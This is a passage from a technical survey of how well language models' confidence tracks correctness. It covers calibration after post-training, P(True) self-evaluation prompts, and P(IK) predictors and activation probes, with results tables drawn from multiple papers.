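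The smaller Gemma model's final ECE of 0.421 is about equal to its error rate, which is what a model would get if it gave almost every chosen answer a confidence near 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues state that they score all four options, but that method would give such a model an ECE of only about 0.21. The published values therefore probably cover only the chosen option, which matters when comparing them with values from other papers.

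Two other papers report similar results. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B is well calibrated on MMLU as a base model but significantly overconfident in several post-trained versions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports polarised probabilities in scientific question answering.

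Researchers have proposed several causes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models, which score responses during training, often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct. They also cite preference collapse, in which training on human preferences makes a model ignore alternative answers that may be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for accuracy end up rewarding guesses.

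### When calibration over meanings arises

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns answers to questions. The two coincide when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, because one token is the whole answer. For free text, it isn't obvious why training a model to predict tokens should give it calibrated probabilities over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation and test it using agreement among sampled answers.

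Suppose that on questions where a base model's most common answer has a share of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better with a simple change:

new P(string) ∝ P(string) × e^τ if the string gives the most common answer

new P(string) ∝ P(string) otherwise

With e^τ = 0.64, the share falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The expected loss per question falls from 0.696 to 0.673, because

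−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696 and −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment that depends only on the share of the most common answer can reduce its loss. Training a base model reduces this same loss, so the model should already have learned any adjustment that lowers the loss and is easy to learn.

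To learn the adjustment easily, a model needs an internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, because it writes one token at a time and has to start shifting probability at the first token. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise this loss, or when a model reasons first and can't predict its final answer in advance.

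In this argument, only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. The idea that training removes every easy improvement is an informal assumption, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove a weaker version of the claim about which improvements are easy.

Their experiments cover Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Models answered with a short phrase, a full sentence or a chain of reasoning, which gave more than 650 evaluations in all. The results largely followed the predictions:

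- **Direct answers from base models** were well calibrated in nearly all cases, whether the model wrote a phrase or a sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones, unlike the models in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.
- **Post-trained models** were often miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained only on example responses were better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
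- **Base models that reasoned first** were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it.

The underconfidence depends partly on what agreement is used to predict. If 60% of samples are right for each question in a set, and agreement is therefore 0.6, the most common answer is still right every time. Agreement then matches the chance that a single sample is right, but is far too low as an estimate of whether the most common answer is right. Someone who shows users one sampled answer therefore needs a different calibration test from someone who takes a vote.

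Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the model's own final answers from the question alone. The original model tended to be worse calibrated when these predictions had larger errors. The test covered only one set of mathematics problems. Most of the large errors came from answers with reasoning, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of predictability from other effects of reasoning.

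The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, would be consistent with the theory. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they gave their models the answer options.

### Evidence from 2026

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, minimises the same kind of loss as base model training, so the theory predicts that it does less harm than reinforcement learning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It measures the total variation distance between a model's samples and a target distribution, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

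For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of training, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused a sizeable part of the increase. Base models weren't reliable either. All three that the paper compared with their post-trained versions failed both targets with five outcomes. Matching a given distribution is a different task from being calibrated about facts, so these results don't refute the theory, but they suggest that supervised fine-tuning can distort the spread of samples that agreement relies on.

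*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a reasoning model's calibration depends on the training method and on when one measures confidence. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before they began to reason. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's judgments of text that the learner wrote, led to inverse calibration, where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. For these models, keeping only the most confident completed answers before a vote made the results worse. Supervised fine-tuning made the reasoning follow similar patterns, so right and wrong answers could have overlapping confidence scores. This is mainly a failure of discrimination, which the theory doesn't address.

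The theory also leaves open whether reinforcement learning can preserve calibration if the reward encourages it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes such a reward. During training, the model gives several answers to each question and earns reward both for correct answers and for agreement between samples when the answer is correct but not when it is wrong. This requires reference answers and access to the model's weights, so it is an option for developers, not for users of a closed model.

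## P(True): asking the model whether its answer is correct

P(True) avoids the paraphrase problem by asking the model, in a separate prompt, whether its answer is correct. However the answer was worded, the model can reply only "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The method needs no training, but it needs token probabilities and a second call to the model.

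### Running the method

The researcher samples an answer, usually at temperature 1, and puts it into a new prompt together with the question. In the format of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
Proposed Answer: Thomas Jefferson
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researcher then reads the probabilities of the two labels. Suppose the model gives 0.62 to "(A)", 0.18 to "(B)" and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens. Dividing by the total for the two labels gives

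P(True) = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18) = 0.775

The same number comes from the difference between the two logits, because the other tokens cancel out:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit of True − logit of False))

Here the difference is ln(0.62 / 0.18) = 1.24. If the tokenizer splits "(A)" into several tokens, as many do, the researcher ends the prompt with the opening bracket and reads the probability of the letter that follows.

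### Choices that change the score

The prompt can include worked examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct label. Kadavath and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt with six examples, three true and three false, covering trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They used the first version they tried, without optimising it. In other runs they used 20 examples from the task itself, which requires graded answers. They call the runs with the fixed prompt "zero-shot" even though it contains six examples, so a test with no examples at all is harder than their zero-shot setting.

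The prompt can also show other answers the model gave to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues draw five samples, list them as "brainstormed ideas" and ask the model whether one of them is correct. If four of the five are Jefferson and the model is asked about Monroe, the list is evidence against Monroe. This version of P(True) therefore uses some of the same information as measuring how often sampled answers agree.

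If the prompt asks for the word "True" or "False" instead of a letter, the probability may be spread over several spellings. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the common single-token versions of each word, including capitals and versions with a leading space. Suppose " True" gets 0.40, "True" 0.15 and "TRUE" 0.07, while " False" gets 0.06 and "False" 0.12. The sums are 0.62 and 0.18, so P(True) is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18) = 0.775. Counting only the versions with a leading space would give 0.87, and counting only "True" and "False" without one would give 0.56.

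A model may also favour the first option or the letter A regardless of what it stands for. Kadavath and colleagues' prompts always use (A) for True, so a preference for A would raise every score. Running the prompt again with the labels swapped reveals this bias. If P(True) is 0.775 with True as (A) and 0.60 with True as (B), averaging the two logit differences and converting back to a probability gives 0.69. Averaging removes the bias completely if the bias adds a constant to the logit of A, but it doubles the number of calls.

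### Self-evaluation in base models

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They first used answers written by people: the correct option and one random wrong option from each BIG-bench question. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

They then had the models judge their own samples on five tasks. TriviaQA, arithmetic and Lambada (supplying a missing word in a passage) need short answers, while HumanEval and GSM8K need long ones. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the model judged complete written solutions to them.

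With the fixed prompt, the largest model separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Typical samples had a P(True) close to 0.5, and almost all the arithmetic samples scored above 0.5. Using 20 graded examples from the task made calibration much better but improved AUROC only a little. This is likely because the examples show the model roughly how often answers to such questions are right, which helps it set the overall level of its scores but doesn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

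Adding the five comparison samples clearly improved performance on the short-answer tasks. The benefit was smaller on HumanEval and GSM8K, perhaps because two correct programs or solutions can look quite different, which makes agreement harder to see. Using 20 examples together with comparison samples gave the best Brier score on every task. Brier scores for the smaller models are less informative, because those models got almost every problem wrong on some tasks.

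Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The growing gap is weak evidence by itself, because it can appear even if the checking doesn't improve. For example, if a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right 5% of the time will be right on 17% of the answers that pass, a gain of 12 points. With the same check, a model that is right 30% of the time will be right on 63% of the answers that pass, a gain of 33 points.

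An experiment in which models judged answers from models of other sizes gives better evidence that checking improves with model size. Larger models had higher AUROCs as judges, even when they judged their own samples, and AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers in this way. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge.

### When a check adds information

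P(True) is most useful when judging an answer is easier than producing it and the judgment doesn't repeat the original mistake. For example, confirming that 7 × 13 = 91 is easier than finding the factors of 91. But deciding whether James Monroe was the third president takes the same knowledge as naming the third president. A model that has learned the wrong name is likely to give it as the answer and then assign it a high P(True).

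P(True) is usually read from the first token or so after the prompt, so the model can't write out any steps before judging an answer, even if the answer is a whole program or mathematical solution. This may be another reason why the comparison samples helped less with long answers.

The finding about smaller models fits the idea that a model has trouble recognizing its own mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may be close to the boundary between answers it would accept and reject, or that it may be overconfident about them. But smaller models probably also make cruder mistakes, which are easier for any judge to catch.

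*Same Answer, Different Confidence* offers a closer test, although it uses stated confidence instead of P(True). It asks post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to rate answers without telling them who wrote each one. On questions a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the reference answer. The models were also poor at recognising right answers. They gave the reference answer more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer in only 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46% and less in 22%. Since authorship was hidden, the models' preference for their own mistakes may reflect agreement with the content.

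### P(True) against semantic entropy

The first papers on semantic entropy used P(True) as a baseline, and it did badly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, tested OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. P(True) was so far behind on TriviaQA that Kuhn and colleagues left it out of their opening chart to avoid stretching the scale.

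Kuhn and colleagues used smaller models than the earlier P(True) experiments and, for lack of computing power, put 10 examples in the prompt instead of 20. Having fewer examples may not explain much of the gap, since examples had mainly helped calibration and this comparison used AUROC. The smaller models are a more likely cause, because P(True) had improved with model size.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with six post-trained models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across the 30 combinations of these models with five question sets, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for P(True). P(True) did about as well as ordinary entropy (0.691) and a classifier trained on the models' internal states (0.687).

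Their P(True) prompt contained a few examples and a list of the model's alternative answers, so the model could see some of the ways its answers disagreed. Even so, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, worked better than asking the model to judge one answer against the list. Semantic entropy also beat a version of P(True) adapted to longer text in a test on 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4.

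Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time, but in principle P(True) can, if the model judges the answer false when asked about it. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and they suggest that it might become more competitive for very capable models on subjects those models understand well. Their results are for models from 2023. Both papers compared methods by how well they rank answers, so neither shows how well calibrated P(True) was.

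### P(True) against answer likelihood

Semantic entropy needs several samples, but for multiple-choice questions, a researcher who has already computed the likelihood of each option can get a confidence score from those likelihoods without another model call. Phalod tests whether P(True) is good enough to justify its extra call, using five small models on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

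The test scores the full text of each option. One baseline averages the log probabilities of the option's tokens and the other sums them, and a softmax over the options turns either score into a confidence. The two confidences can differ greatly. If two ten-token options have total log probabilities of −4 and −10, summing gives the first option a confidence of 0.998. Averaging gives scores of −0.4 and −1.0, so the first option's confidence is 0.65.

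P(True) measures the model's confidence in the answer with the highest average. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers and the AUROC for the first of two wordings of the P(True) prompt.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
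| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
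| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers better than either baseline for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. On TruthfulQA, it never beat the summed likelihood. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363 for TinyLlama, so wrong answers usually received higher scores than right ones.

If Qwen2.5 7B must keep its error rate at or below 10% on the questions it answers, it can answer 46% of ARC questions using P(True) and 33% using the summed likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the figures are 0.3% and 12%. These figures may also reflect differences in accuracy, because the summed likelihood picks its own answers, which may be more or less accurate than the ones P(True) judges.

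Changing the opening sentence of the P(True) prompt made little difference on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, it raised P(True)'s AUROC for Qwen2.5 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620, so P(True) looked worse than the average likelihood with one wording and slightly better with the other.

Good ranking often came with poor calibration:

| Task | Model | Brier: average | Brier: summed | Brier: P(True) | ECE: average | ECE: summed | ECE: P(True) |
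|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.269 | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.119 | 0.216 | 0.272 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.268 | 0.204 | 0.238 | 0.166 | 0.155 | 0.239 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.221 | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.080 | 0.336 | 0.538 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.427 | 0.582 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.339 |
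| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 0.242 | 0.109 | 0.237 | 0.073 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.244 | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.075 | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.260 | 0.271 | 0.363 | 0.123 | 0.252 | 0.351 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.194 | 0.344 | 0.552 | 0.040 | 0.392 | 0.591 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.419 | 0.550 | 0.392 | 0.399 | 0.556 | 0.340 |

The most striking case is Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, where P(True) has an excellent AUROC of 0.886 but a Brier score of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.240 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.602, the model's accuracy. P(True) beats a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy in only three of the ten rows, this one and the two for Phi-2. Phi-2 is the only base model of the five, which fits the pattern that post-training harms calibration, but one model isn't enough to establish the cause.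 Where P(True) ranks answers well, as it does for Qwen2.5 7B, rescaling the scores on labelled data could correct much of the calibration error.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent false answer. This would fit the results, since TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions, and the same misconception may affect both the model's answer and its check of that answer. But the two question sets differ in many other ways, and Phalod presents this explanation only as an interpretation.

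The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill are weak evidence about reasoning models. The model's accuracy of 27.8% on ARC-Challenge is close to guessing among four options, which suggests that scoring option texts without letting the model reason doesn't suit it. All five models are also small and old by late 2026 standards.

### Whose answer the model thinks it is judging

A base model sees one continuous text, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that it has no explicit way to tell its own samples from text someone else supplied. A chat template provides one by marking each turn as the user's or the assistant's. To test whether this affects P(True), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an MMLU question and an answer, placed in either the assistant's or the user's turn, and then asked whether the answer was correct.

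They did this for all four options of each question, so the assistant's "own" answer was often one that the model would not have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, separately from the effect of the model having produced it. These are the ECEs of P(True):

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, answer in assistant's turn | Post-trained, answer in user's turn |
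|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average P(True) by 0.158 and closed about half the gap in ECE between the post-trained and base models. The benefit ranged from almost nothing for Qwen3 4B to 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B. As with letter probabilities, most of the harm to calibration came from post-training. Even without the template, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.272.

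Placing the answer in the assistant's turn also raised the average ECE of P(True) outside multiple choice, by 0.142 on GSM8K, 0.071 on TruthfulQA and 0.063 on MMLU questions without listed options. It raised GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.077 and its average confidence by 0.076 on ordinary MMLU questions.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, should have the opposite effect and make models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the result as a form of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. Another possibility is that the assistant's turns in training data mostly contain good answers, so the model learns to expect text there to be right.

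Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's turn, which requires no extra computation or labelled data. However, this doesn't make P(True) reliable. Exactly one option in four is correct, so giving every option a confidence of 0.25 would yield an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer in the user's turn, P(True) had a worse average Brier score, 0.208, and only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B did better than a constant 0.25. It is also unclear whether the change helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers report ECE, Brier scores and average confidence but not AUROC. Much of the gain could come from lowering scores that were too high.

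## P(IK): predicting whether the model will answer correctly

P(True) requires an existing answer, but P(IK) is available before the model writes anything, so a system can use it to decide whether to answer a question, look up a source first or pass the question to a stronger model. P(IK) takes more work to set up, because someone has to grade many of the model's answers and train a predictor on the results.

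### From graded samples to a probability

Kadavath and colleagues draw 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and grade every one. If 20 are right and 10 are wrong, the training set gets 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

To make the prediction, they add an output head to the model. This is a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a single logit, separate from the logits for the next token, and the logit gives a probability p. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for this question averages

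loss = −(20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p)) / 30

The loss is lowest when 20/p = 10/(1 − p), or p = 0.667. The loss is 0.637 at that point, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.838 at p = 0.9. The predictor therefore learns to output the fraction of samples that are right, even though each label is only "know" or "don't know".

The head produces a number after every token, but Kadavath and colleagues apply the loss only at the last token of the question and read the score there too. They train the whole model along with the head, so the finished predictor differs slightly from the model whose answers it predicts.

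The labels are noisy. If the true chance of a right answer is 0.667, the share of right answers among 30 samples has a standard deviation of 0.086. Because of this noise, Kadavath and colleagues found it important to use larger than normal batches of 7,680 examples. They also put ten solved questions in each TriviaQA prompt, so that answers nearly always came in a format that string matching could grade.

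In another version, they trained the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped this would make solved examples in the prompt help a lot on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they set this version aside, though they thought it worth returning to.

### Familiar and new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one predictor on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and writing Python functions that have to pass tests. GSM8K was new to both. These are the results for the model with 52 billion parameters:

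| Task | AUROC: trained on TriviaQA | AUROC: trained on four tasks | Brier: trained on TriviaQA | Brier: trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The first predictor was very well calibrated on TriviaQA, and it was even better at ranking arithmetic problems than trivia questions. The arithmetic set ranges from one-digit sums to three-digit multiplications, so a predictor may be able to infer much about which problems the model will get wrong from the size of the numbers alone.

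On new tasks, P(IK) scores were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. Arithmetic had the highest AUROC but a worse Brier score than TriviaQA. On Lambada, the predictor gave almost every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Training on all four tasks fixed this, but Lambada was then one of the training tasks. On GSM8K, training on more tasks improved the ranking of questions but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. A P(IK) predictor used on a new task will therefore probably need to be recalibrated on graded questions from that task.

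The Brier scores can mislead because Kadavath and colleagues computed them against a yes-or-no label, which counts a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers are right. If 20 of 30 samples are right, the label is 1, so the ideal prediction of 0.667 adds 0.111 to the sum of squared errors, while an overconfident 0.95 adds only 0.0025. The GSM8K scores also look better than they should, because the model gets most of these problems wrong.

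### Source texts and hints

The predictor was trained only on questions by themselves, but other text in the prompt also affected its score. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average score, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

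An article could raise P(IK) just by being about the right subject. Kadavath and colleagues tested this more closely by adding hints to GSM8K problems. Good hints were correct worked solutions, and showing more of the solution generally raised P(IK). Bad hints were model-written solutions that led to a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with good hints, but still somewhat too high. Hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK).

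P(IK) therefore tracked a text's relevance more reliably than its correctness. When a system retrieves a document, a high P(IK) afterward is weak evidence that the document is correct.

### Cheaper predictors

Retraining a whole model takes a lot of compute, so later researchers have trained far fewer parameters. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Their predictor reads the question and a proposed answer, so like P(True), and unlike P(IK), it estimates the probability that this particular answer is correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods that involve no training, and adding more data helped less after about 5,000. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions cut the average ECE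 from 29.9% to 10.8% but hardly changed AUROC.

A probe needs even less compute. It is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text), and training it leaves the model unchanged. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, probes did worse than LoRA when the model had to answer without seeing options.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, apply a very simple probe to the question alone. They record the activations h of one layer at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0 and grade the answer. They then average the activations for the questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, and score a new question by how far it lies along the line between the two averages:

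w = average(right) − average(wrong)

score = (h − m) · w / |w|, where m is the midpoint of the two averages

This score can rank questions, but it is not a probability, so a further fitting step must convert it to one before anyone can check its calibration. It also predicts whether greedy answers will be correct, not whether samples at temperature 1 will be.

Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with a classifier that used only a text embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and contains nothing about the model being tested. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs are:

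| Test set | Probe | Text embedding | Stated confidence before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The embedding did slightly better on the task it was trained on, but the probe transferred much better to other factual questions and simple arithmetic. None of the methods was much use on GSM8K. These results are averages, and there were some exceptions. On simple arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

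The probe performed robustly with only 160 graded questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with the full training set. But probes trained on the smaller datasets mostly found unrelated directions, which suggests that some of them relied on clues specific to their dataset.

The GSM8K result reflects a failure to transfer from trivia, as probes trained on mathematics or code can predict success in those domains. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.84 for probes predicting whether greedy answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are correct on three sets of mathematics problems, against 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt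 length.

Reasoning makes it harder to predict whether the model will answer correctly. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that the result depends more on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the information may still be there but be harder for the simple probe to extract. However, on another set of problems, the same kind of flexible probe was much worse than the simple one at predicting the share of sampled answers that were correct.

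Correctness can also be predicted after the model has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies a probe to a model's activations 48 tokens into its reasoning. Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of these responses were wrong, and surface features of the text predicted success across questions about as well as the probe did.

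Even an imperfect predictor can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each of several models and reasoning settings, and sent each question to the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less. On GSM8K, it picked a small mathematics model that was 94.5% accurate at a cost of $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort was 94.4% accurate at $2.40.

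### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A predictor can do well by learning which questions are hard, without detecting anything about what a particular model knows. Kapoor and colleagues compare such a predictor to someone who can't speak a language but has a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in it.

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. Both models answered many of the same questions correctly, so the useful cases were the 650 TriviaQA questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

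| TriviaQA questions | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Known only to A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Known only to B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was about 0.06 higher on the questions that it alone could answer. If the scores measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to the same group of questions. But the effect is small, and it doesn't show that either model has special access to its own knowledge. Each predictor was trained on its own model's graded answers, so A's predictor could have learned from them that A is weak on opera, for example. Any other model trained on the same graded answers could have learned this too.

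A second experiment deals with this by training both models on each record. With A's record, the AUROC was 0.863 whether training started from A or B. With B's record, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. This mixed result would follow if models had a small advantage in predicting their own correctness and B were a slightly better starting point in general.

Lucky guesses are a different problem because they inflate the label itself. In the composite-number example, even a perfect predictor would output 0.75, so better training can't help. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason.

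Later experiments found weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. They also trained predictors after replacing the answers with wrong ones but keeping the original labels, so the predictors could learn only from the questions. These predictors did about as well as a probe but much worse than predictors trained on the real answers. Predictors trained on the real answers therefore learn partly which questions are difficult and partly whether the answer fits the question.

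Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. They conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, but these two results are weak evidence for that. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, and two models that had learned almost nothing would also have had similar accuracy.

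Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give another reason for such ties in *Masked by Consensus*. Pairs of their three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on one model's activations can therefore predict another model's success by predicting the first model's success.

On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done. On these questions, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for all three models on all three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew in the later layers, which would fit a model retrieving something from its own memory.

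This is the best evidence that P(IK) can contain some self-knowledge, but the test tends to exaggerate the advantage of using a model's own activations. One model answers each of these questions correctly and the other answers incorrectly, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success leads to the wrong prediction.

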